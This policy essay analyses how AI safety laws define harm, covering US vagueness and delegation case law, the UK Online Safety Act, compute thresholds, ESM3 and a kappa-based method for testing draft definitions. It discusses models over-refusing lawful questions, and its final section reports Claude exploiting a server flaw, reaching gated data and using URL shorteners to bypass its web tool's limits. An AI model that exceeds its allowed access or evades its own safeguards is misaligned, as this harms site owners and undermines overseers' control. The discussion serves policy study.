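Courts apply the vagueness test less strictly to business regulation. The Supreme Court explained why in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), when it upheld an Illinois village's ordinance requiring shops to have a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Business rules usually cover a narrower subject than general criminal laws. Companies also have to plan ahead, so a court can expect them to read the law, and they can often ask an official what it means. The Court added that courts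 tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil or when a law punishes only people who act knowingly, and less when a law might discourage speech.

Most of these factors favor the state frontier AI laws. Their main duties fall on large companies, which have lawyers to interpret them, and the penalties are civil. A court would probably not be persuaded to strike down SB 315 by the trade group NetChoice's complaint that nobody can say what "meaningful" human oversight means. Under SB 315, an auditor mostly compares a developer's conduct with a framework that the developer wrote, so the developer would have difficulty arguing that it had no notice of what it had committed to do.

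A law that penalized a developer for failing to prevent "public harm" would be more vulnerable. The FRONTIER Act falls in between. Its phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is loose and its penalties are heavy, but developers could consult the evaluation plans that the Department of Commerce approves. The bill would be stronger still if it let developers ask the department for a written interpretation before releasing a model, since the Supreme Court gave weight to that kind of procedure in *Hoffman Estates*.

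### California's Age-Appropriate Design Code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, which covers online services that children are likely to use. Before offering a new feature, a company would have had to report on the risks of "material detriment to children" from its data practices and write a plan to reduce them. The report would have had to consider, among other things, whether the design could expose children to harmful content. NetChoice sued, and a federal district court blocked the whole law in 2023.

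In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on the reporting duty in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* but lifted most of the rest of the block. The court found that the duty probably violated the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to state opinions as well as from censorship. A company would have had to tell the government whether lawful material might harm children and then act on its answer, which would in effect have made it a censor for the state. Because the duty depended on the content of speech, California had to show that no less restrictive measure would work. It failed to do so because it could have, for example, encouraged voluntary filters or enforced existing laws.

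However, the judges suggested that a requirement to measure and report certain kinds of risk from a service might be acceptable, and that California's version was a problem because the risk in question was that children would see speech the state disfavored.

The district court blocked the whole law again in 2025. In March 2026 the same three appeals judges lifted most of that order, because NetChoice had not shown how the law would work across the full range of services it covered. They left in place the block on two provisions, which limited the use of children's data and banned "dark patterns" (designs that undermine users' choices). Both provisions depended on whether something was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being, which the judges found too vague.

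California had offered clear examples of detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The judges replied that the hard cases were sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, and that the law gave no guidance on them. A company could also be liable because of one child's reaction to a product that millions use. Penalties were up to $7,500 per child for an intentional violation, so a practice that affected 100,000 children could cost a company $750 million. Requiring that a company have "reason to know" of the detriment did not help, because it still could not tell what counted as detriment.

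The judges also rejected the phrase "best interests of children", even though California's family courts routinely use a similar one. A family judge applies it to one child after hearing evidence about that child's life, whereas a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. AI evaluators face the same problem because they have to judge a model before knowing who will use it or how. A familiar legal phrase may therefore not work as well in an evaluation law.

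All of these rulings are preliminary, and the case has gone back to the district court, as Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round, so the law may remain unenforced for some time. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief in support of the Code, argues in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that NetChoice has mostly lost, because the appeals court has twice lifted most of the lower court's orders and in 2025 upheld a separate California law on addictive feeds. Johnson is right about most of the law, but the duty to assess harm and the bans that depended on an undefined harm both failed.

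SB 53 also uses "material", in the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". The term is easier to defend legally there because the law's casualty and damage thresholds clearly rule out harms like hurt feelings.

### Assessing a model or judging speech

A law could require a test of whether a model helps untrained people plan a biological attack. The test would produce a number, such as a rise of eight percentage points in successful plans, and neither the developer nor the evaluator would have to say which lawful ideas are harmful to people. The 2024 ruling's remark about acceptable kinds of risk seems to apply to this test and equally to tests for cyberattacks and loss of control, though no court has yet confirmed this.

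A requirement to assess harmful manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice, would be harder to defend in the United States. A developer that had to decide whether its model's arguments about immigration distort voters' beliefs would be judging lawful political speech, much as companies would have done under the Design Code. A drafter could reduce this problem by having evaluators measure persuasion without regard to the message. For example, an evaluator could pick 40 topics at random, have the model argue a randomly chosen side of each, and report how far opinions moved, without deciding which opinions were harmful. A court might still object if the law then required the developer to make its model less persuasive.

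Who has to give the opinion also matters. Courts have long let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, under a lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The outcome of an uplift trial is probably such a fact, while "the catastrophic risk is low" is closer to an opinion. A drafter could require developers to disclose test results and methods, and leave the overall judgment to an independent evaluator, who has agreed to give one. The developer might still object to publishing the evaluator's findings on its own website, as Illinois requires for a summary of each audit. The law could avoid that dispute by having a state agency publish the findings.

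### Lawsuits against state AI laws

As of early December 2026, neither a company nor the federal government appears to have sued to block SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or SB 315. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), has challenged three other state AI laws.

The California case could affect the frontier laws most. It challenges AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a judge refused to suspend the law and that the case is now before a federal appeals court. The outcome depends largely on how strictly that court reviews laws that require disclosure. The company wants the strictest test, the trial judge used an intermediate one, and California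 wants the most lenient. A broad win for the company could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. A win on vagueness or trade secrets alone would probably threaten them less, because it would depend more on the details of AB 2013.

The Colorado case directly involves the definition of harm. Colorado's SB 24-205 required "reasonable care" to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) describes four constitutional claims that xAI made in April. One is that the law was too vague because it left the state attorney general to define its main terms, including "high-risk artificial intelligence system", in later rules.

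The federal government joined the case two weeks later. The attorney general's January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), had set up a Justice Department unit to challenge state AI laws, following an executive order from President Trump. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

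No judge has decided whether Colorado's law was constitutional. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) explains that the company and the state agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one, based on notice instead of comprehensive assessments, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the pause was still in force in October, when the state was about to hold a hearing on its rules. The agreement allows the company to seek an injunction once those rules are final.

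The company also challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge refused an injunction in September mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and the company has appealed. The refusal therefore gives little indication of how a court would treat a definition of harm.

The threat of federal action has not stopped states from passing AI laws. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois passed SB 315 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. A challenge to the Illinois audit requirement is still quite possible, though a developer might wait until closer to 2028, when the first audit is due.

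### Letting a private evaluator define harm

Open-ended terms give power to whoever defines them. Under the US Constitution, Congress can let an agency fill in a law's details only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Private bodies can help, but courts expect a public official to stay in charge.

The Supreme Court applied both rules in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telephone companies to support service for poor and rural customers, without setting an amount. A private non-profit company estimates the costs each quarter. If it projects $2 billion in costs and the telephone companies expect $6 billion in relevant revenue, each company must contribute a third of its share of that revenue. An advocacy group argued that Congress had given away its power to tax and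 that the FCC had then passed that power to a private company.

The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, since the FCC may not collect more than the program needs. The Court accepted the private company's role because the company only advises. The FCC can revise the company's figures, and FCC rules forbid the company to make policy or interpret unclear parts of the law.

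The FRONTIER Act would probably survive this test. Its phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is no looser than "sufficient", and the Department of Commerce would license evaluators and approve their plans. The Act would be more likely to fail the test if the department approved every plan without reading it, or if evaluators decided what the statute means during an assessment. A drafter could copy the FCC's rule and require evaluators to refer unclear terms to the department.

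These limits on Congress do not apply in the same way to state legislatures, which have to follow their own state constitutions. Of the state proposals, Ohio's HB 628 looks the most exposed to a legal challenge, because a private evaluator would define acceptable mitigation, and that definition could weaken an injured person's claim in court. The state would mainly defend the bill by pointing to the attorney general's power to reject a definition.

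In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves on the best reading of an unclear federal statute, although they can still find an agency's expertise persuasive. The ruling ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The case arose because the government had told herring fishermen to pay up to about $710 a day for the observers who monitored their catch, and the statute did not clearly say whether the government could do so.

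If the FRONTIER Act passed without a definition of "loss of control", the Department of Commerce might decide that the phrase covered any agent that ignored a stop command for five seconds. A developer could ask a judge to read it differently, and the judge would not have to defer to the department. An evaluator's reading would carry even less weight. But the Supreme Court also said that Congress can give an agency discretion, either by expressly letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A drafter who wants the department to define "loss of control" should therefore say so in the bill. The department would then have to follow its own definition consistently, which the financial regulators in the MetLife case failed to do.

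### The rulemaking objection to SB 813

State agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and defend it in court if someone sues. In an objection reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce said the June 2026 version of SB 813 did not explain whether a new commission's safety standards would be advice, unofficial benchmarks for regulators or conditions for complying with other laws. The Chamber feared that "quasi-regulatory standards" would develop without public comment, rules of evidence or judicial review.

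The concern was reasonable even though the standards were voluntary. If a chatbot injured someone, their lawyer could have pointed out that the developer had never met the state's advanced safety standard, and a jury might have treated that standard as the legal minimum. The committee suggested that the bill's author consider tying adoption of the standards to normal rulemaking.

The legislature removed the commission and its standards instead. The final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, does not mention the rulemaking statute. That statute usually applies to any rule of general application unless the legislature makes an exception, so the Government Operations Agency will probably have to follow it when writing criteria for designating evaluators.

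The Chamber's objection now applies more strongly in one respect, because each evaluator chooses its own benchmarks and private benchmarks do not go through public rulemaking. The agency sees the benchmarks in the evaluator's application, but the public has no right to comment on them. That matters little while an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. If a later law made an audit a full defense, developers could gain legal protection by meeting standards that no public body had debated.

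### "Legal but harmful" in the United Kingdom

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, so the limit on open-ended terms in Britain was political. The Online Safety Bill of March 2022 would have required the largest platforms to assess the risk to adults from some lawful content, and to state in their terms of service how they would treat it. Ministers would have listed the main types of content later, in regulations. Platforms could have chosen to leave such content up.

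Critics on the right and in civil liberties groups expected platforms to delete lawful posts to be safe. Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate to lead the Conservative Party, called the bill "legislating for hurt feelings". In November 2022 the minister in charge, Michelle Donelan, dropped the duties for adults, arguing that they created a category between legal and illegal speech and encouraged companies to remove too much. The bill instead required platforms to enforce their own terms consistently and let adults filter out certain kinds of content. Child safety groups and others regretted the change because a platform with permissive terms now had less to do.

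The Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm simply as "physical or psychological harm". This includes harm from the way content spreads, such as hundreds of people each sending one insulting message to the same person. The definition would be very broad if duties depended on it alone, but most of them also depend on lists:

| Category | Content | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Priority illegal content | Content that amounts to a listed offense, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and some fraud | Use proportionate measures to prevent all users from encountering it |
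| Primary priority content for children | Pornography; content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Use proportionate measures to prevent all children from encountering it |
| Priority content for children | Includes bullying, abuse and hatred based on characteristics such as race, serious violence and dangerous stunts | Protect children in the age groups at risk |
| Other content harmful to children | Unlisted content with "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children" | Protect children in the age groups at risk |

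The last row is a residual clause. Parliament accepted open-ended wording for children after ministers had given up a similar approach for adults, even though "material", "significant" and "appreciable" have no numerical thresholds. The clause also excludes risks from the content's potential financial impact or from the safety or quality of goods shown in it. These exclusions keep the clause from becoming a general duty to police bad purchases. An AI law could similarly exclude harms that consumer protection law already covers.

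The British concern about removing too much lawful speech also applies to AI models, though the dispute has little bearing on testing them for cyberattacks. A developer that faces penalties for an undefined "harm" may train its model to refuse ordinary questions about medicines or chemistry. An evaluator can measure this by asking the model 1,000 lawful questions before and after the developer adds a safeguard. If refusals rise from 20 to 90, the evaluator can report the 70 additional legitimate answers blocked alongside the number of dangerous answers prevented.

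## Updating the definition without leaving it open

A definition precise enough to survive a court challenge can still go out of date. California's list of dangers dates from September 2025, and since then AI agents have broken into other companies' systems and AI models have taken on a growing share of AI research. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. A power to update the law eases that dilemma, provided that developers and evaluators can always find out which models and harms the law currently covers.

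### Who can change what

| Mechanism | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Legislature | Anything |
| Annual recommendations under SB 53 | Legislature, on a state department's advice | Which models and developers the law covers |
| Power dropped from SB 53 | Attorney general, by regulation | Which developers the law covers |
| Rulemaking with annual review, in Anthropic's framework | Government agency | Whatever the statute lets the agency revise |
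| Threshold change under Article 51 of the EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the national governments object | The computing threshold |
| Designation under Article 51 and Annex XIII | European Commission | Whether the heavier duties apply to one general-purpose model |

Amending the law gives the most certainty, because the text stays fixed until the legislature votes again, but it is also the hardest option in Congress. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an override would be "pretty hard" for strong AI rules.

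SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The department must consider new technology, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The required review does not include "catastrophic risk", so the department has no duty to point out dangers missing from that definition. Only the legislature can put its recommendations into effect. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

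State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) was signed on September 18, before the first report from this review was due. It cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes, including a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report. The agency finished on time, in 59 days. But a bill that passes in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, more than fifteen months after the order. The legislature can make a law effective at once with a two-thirds vote, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses.

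Under Anthropic's framework of June 2026, an agency would make updates by rulemaking and review them every year. An annual review requires the agency to consider whether the rule still works, but it can't ensure that the agency finishes a new one. The FAA added its "hazardous" category to the regulation 42 years after the first three categories.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a sensible fallback for this kind of delay. In the text that ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces, an agency would have set the computing threshold by regulation from 2027, and the statute's own definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted. The bill would also have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation automatically each year.

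The European Commission can already do more than any of the US bodies. It can change the threshold of 10^25 operations unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. It can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Designation leaves little doubt about scope because the decision names the model. But neither power lets the Commission change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

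### Computing thresholds

Lawmakers chose computing thresholds because training compute was once a fair guide to what a model could do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

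Most of a leading company's new models are therefore not "frontier models" under the California, New York and Illinois laws. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. It would still have to publish a safety framework, but SB 53's duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to most of its releases. An equally efficient company that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under these laws, including Illinois's audit requirement. McCandlish added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over those attacks.

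The EU's presumption would still cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the European threshold but well below the state one. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them fell below 10^25 too. McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind Claude. That casts some doubt on Epoch AI's count of the models above each threshold, which relies on estimates where companies do not disclose their figures.

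Both thresholds will become less effective as training methods improve. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 4 × 10^25 next year, which is under the state threshold. Two years after that, it will take about 4 × 10^24, which is under both.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would raise costs for smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). He had earlier predicted that Anthropic's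 draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks's estimate of 10^27 for leading models is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure, at least for Anthropic, but the worry about startups is reasonable. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations, including some whose models are years behind the best. A fixed threshold can therefore both miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. A revenue or spending condition like the one in Anthropic's framework solves most of the problem of catching harmless models, but it doesn't help with the dangerous models that the threshold misses.

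Other technical measures have similar defects. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that AI companies pace themselves partly by "pretraining loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of capabilities, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

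| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the most capable of the four. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that improves a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss and prefers a combination of measures that includes testing finished models.

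Computing power still has one advantage over test scores because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended using computing power as an "initial filter" to decide which developers to examine more closely. A law could keep this filter and also cover any model from a large developer that reaches a stated score on a public set of tests. The score should stay fixed until the agency publishes a new one, to avoid the moving reference point in the EU definition.

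### A protein model outside the EU definition

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, judged that it could ease four of the seven steps toward a biological attack. They call these ratings subjective and cite researchers who doubt that such tools add much to the real-world risk. The danger is uncertain, which is a good reason to assess it, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not appear to require an assessment.

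The Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" and perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Recital 98 helps the case for including ESM3, because it treats models as general enough if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision at scale. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. But the criteria in the Commission's non-binding guidelines are more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what the Act leaves out.

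This result looks accidental, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission should consider when it designates a model. The legislators evidently had models that process such sequences in mind, but the Commission can't use the annex until it has accepted that a model is general-purpose.

The gap may be wider than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations as the training compute of the smallest version, the one that anyone can download. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the units of data a model learns from). For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the paper's 771 billion tokens, that is about 6 × 10^21. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If the figure does belong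 to that version, the downloadable one also falls short of the guidelines' threshold of 10^23, and removing the language criterion would not be enough to include it.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines to include models that do many tasks within one field. They favor doing both. Legislators could also amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate models that aren't general-purpose, or the EU could use other laws, such as export controls. The amendment would take longest, but it is the only remedy that would remove the general-purpose requirement from the Act.

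The US state laws miss ESM3 for a simpler reason. They list biological weapons as a danger, but even the largest version of ESM3 used about a ninetieth of the computing power required for a model to be covered. A designation power would fix this if it applied to models of any type or size that materially increase a listed risk. Limiting it to listed risks would keep it from becoming open-ended.

### Automated AI research

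Anthropic's framework includes automated AI research among its four risks, and the state definitions don't. Evidence that this risk should be taken seriously has grown quickly. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, so outsiders can't fully check it.

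Faster research does not injure anyone directly, but it could speed up the other three dangers. If a legislature added it to the causes in SB 53, an evaluator would have to link it to a single incident above the casualty or damage threshold, and no test could establish that link. Faster research would work better as a trigger for other duties. For example, a law could tie the interval between evaluations to the measured speed of development. If development becomes twice as fast, six months allows as much progress as a year did before, so an evaluator who had been testing every six months would need to test every three to keep up.

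Developers can already measure some of this. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August and contributed to more than 90 percent of it. The 26 percent figure depends heavily on what "led" means. A company that counted a project as human-led whenever a researcher approved the plan would report a much lower AI-led share for the same work.

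One of California's proposals has this problem too. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a recommendation to let the state cap "recursive self-improvement", which it describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If a statute used those words, a developer could avoid the cap by having one employee sign off on each design, much as employers in New York City could avoid a bias audit by keeping a recruiter involved. A companion recommendation would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), which an evaluator can check against a company's records.

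Someone still has to decide which computing counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even when companies relabel their work to escape it. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but a limit on that total would also restrict safety research, so they exclude some kinds of work, including narrow safety projects. They would rather count too much than too little, and they accept that no definition will capture exactly which work improves AI.

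Amodei's latest proposal avoids much of the difficulty by setting a waiting period. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. An auditor could check either period using the company's logs, although "more capable" would need a definition.

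### A residual clause with limits

SB 1047's residual clause covered unlisted harms of comparable severity automatically. A developer would have had to guess which harms those were, and might have learned the answer only in court. A legislature can get most of the benefit by giving an agency the power to add dangers to a published list. Until the agency adds one, developers and evaluators have no duties concerning it. Six limits would keep the power under control:

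- **Severity.** The new danger must be able to cause harm on the scale the statute already sets.
- **Written reason.** The agency must publish its evidence and explain how a model could cause the harm.
- **Notice.** Developers, evaluators and the public get time to comment before the listing becomes final.
- **Start date.** The listing states the day from which evaluators must test for the danger.
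- **Expiry.** The listing lapses after a fixed period, such as two years, unless the agency renews it with current evidence.
- **Court review.** A developer can ask a judge whether the agency stayed within these limits.

An agency might publish a proposal on March 1, take comments until April 15, issue the final listing on June 1 and require testing from September 1. An evaluator who signs a contract in July would then know that any assessment starting in the fall will cover the danger. The expiry date addresses Amodei's concern that a fixed list fills up with unimportant requirements, because someone has to justify each added item again to keep it on the list.

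The severity limit is the most likely to cause arguments. It would let an agency add a new route to a familiar kind of disaster, such as an attack on the water supply that an AI carries out under human supervision, which SB 53 probably excludes because of that supervision. Automated AI research would be much harder to add, because the agency would have to explain how faster research leads to mass casualties, and METR's findings cover only the speed. The legislature should probably list that danger itself. The severity limit would also exclude slow harms, like the medicine errors discussed earlier, unless the legislature first changed the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

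### Is this too slow for AI?

In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that rules on recursive self-improvement have to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most, because AI might be able to do essentially all the work of developing its successors by the summer of 2027. The timetable above takes six months from proposal to testing, and the agency would need time before that to gather evidence. If Wiblin is right, the ordinary procedure could easily finish too late. Even if the forecast is off by a year or two, a new danger could appear in a model that reaches millions of users within weeks.

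In an emergency, the agency could list a danger immediately but temporarily, publish its reasons the same day and take comments afterward. California's emergency regulations work roughly like this. They last 180 days, and an agency can readopt them twice for 90 days each while it completes the normal procedure.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a stricter version in the November recommendations, for shutting down a model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Their order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. An emergency listing could require less evidence than a shutdown, because it would only oblige developers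 to test for the danger and report what they find. The court decision upholding medical checks for cottonseed workers gives this some support.

An agency might still rely on emergency listings to avoid public comment. The law could prevent this by barring the agency from relisting the same danger without new evidence. A harder problem is that there may be no test for the danger when the listing takes effect. The law could then require the developer to give the evaluator its incident logs and any relevant experiments, and the evaluator to state in the report which questions nobody could yet answer.

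## Testing a draft definition on real cases

Drafters can find many of the problems described so far before a legislature votes. They can have several people separately apply the draft to the same events, then look at where the answers differ.

### Running the test

For every case, each reader should answer whether an evaluator must examine this kind of danger and whether the developer would have to report the event if it happened. Readers should answer both because wording that works for one question can fail for the other.

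About forty cases is a manageable number, and most of them should lie near the boundary of the definition. Everyone will agree that the definition should cover a plan to cause a pandemic and exclude a misspelled email, so the drafter learns very little from such cases. Real incidents are the best source because they contain awkward facts that nobody would think to invent. The drafter can create more cases by changing one fact at a time, for example by adding a person who watched the model throughout. Before showing the cases to anyone else, the drafter should write down the answer the law ought to give for each.

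The readers should be people who would have to use the law, such as an evaluator, a regulator and a developer's lawyer. They work alone, using the same page of facts for each case. They have to choose whether the case is "in" or "out" of the definition, mark any answer they doubt, and underline the words that decided each answer. The lawyer should argue for the narrowest reading a court might accept, since developers will pay someone to do that once the law is in force.

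When two readers disagree about a case, the drafter needs to know whether they understood a word differently or believed different facts. For example, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), a software-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes new attacks on encryption methods. It labels the event a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no harm had occurred but harm was plausible later, and it gives a reason for rejecting each of the other labels. That is a good format for readers to copy. However, the entry argues that harm is plausible because AI and quantum computers might together break Bitcoin's cryptography, but the main attack works only on a signature scheme that nobody had deployed. A second reader who knew this might reject the label while agreeing about what "hazard" means, and rewriting the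 definition would not settle that disagreement.

The drafter then rewrites the words that caused the most trouble and repeats the test with some new cases added, because a redraft can fit the old ones by luck. At fifteen minutes a case, forty cases take each reader ten hours.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two readers agree is a poor measure, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, corrects for chance agreement. In the following invented example, an evaluator and a lawyer classify forty cases.

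| | Lawyer: in | Lawyer: out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator: in** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Evaluator: out** | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | 12 | 28 | 40 |

They agree on 28 cases, or 70 percent. The evaluator answers "in" half the time and the lawyer 30 percent of the time. If they were answering at random at those rates, both would say "in" for 15 percent of cases (0.5 × 0.3) and both would say "out" for 35 percent (0.5 × 0.7), so they would agree on half. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

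(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In ten of the table's twelve disagreements, the evaluator said "in" and the lawyer said "out", so the lawyer is probably reading some word more narrowly. Suppose the lawyer underlined "meaningful" in "no meaningful human oversight" in eight of those ten cases. The drafter could replace the phrase with a test, such as whether a person approved each action that affected an outside system. If the readers then agree on 36 of 40 new cases, and each calls half of them "in", kappa rises to 0.80.

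The correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose both readers say "out" for 36 of the forty cases, and each says "in" for a different two of the remaining four. They agree 90 percent of the time, yet kappa is about −0.05 because they never agree that the law covers a case. A drafter who pads the test with easy cases could report 90 percent agreement and miss the readers' disagreement about which cases the law covers.

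With forty cases, a measured kappa of 0.40 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a small improvement between drafts is weak evidence that the definition got better. Kappa has no natural passing mark, but a drafter should want a higher value for a definition that can stop a release than for one that decides what to test. If there are more than two readers, the drafter can calculate kappa for each pair to find the two who disagree most.

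Readers can also agree on what a definition covers even when it covers the wrong things. If a draft covered "any risk", every reader would answer "in" for every case, and kappa could not be calculated because the expected agreement would be 100 percent. The drafter can catch a definition that is wrong in this way by comparing readers' answers with the drafter's own list of intended answers.

### Three sets of events from 2026 and an invented case

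Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behavior on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that normally required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the server belonged to a university and that Claude got into it after an error stopped it from finishing a calculation.

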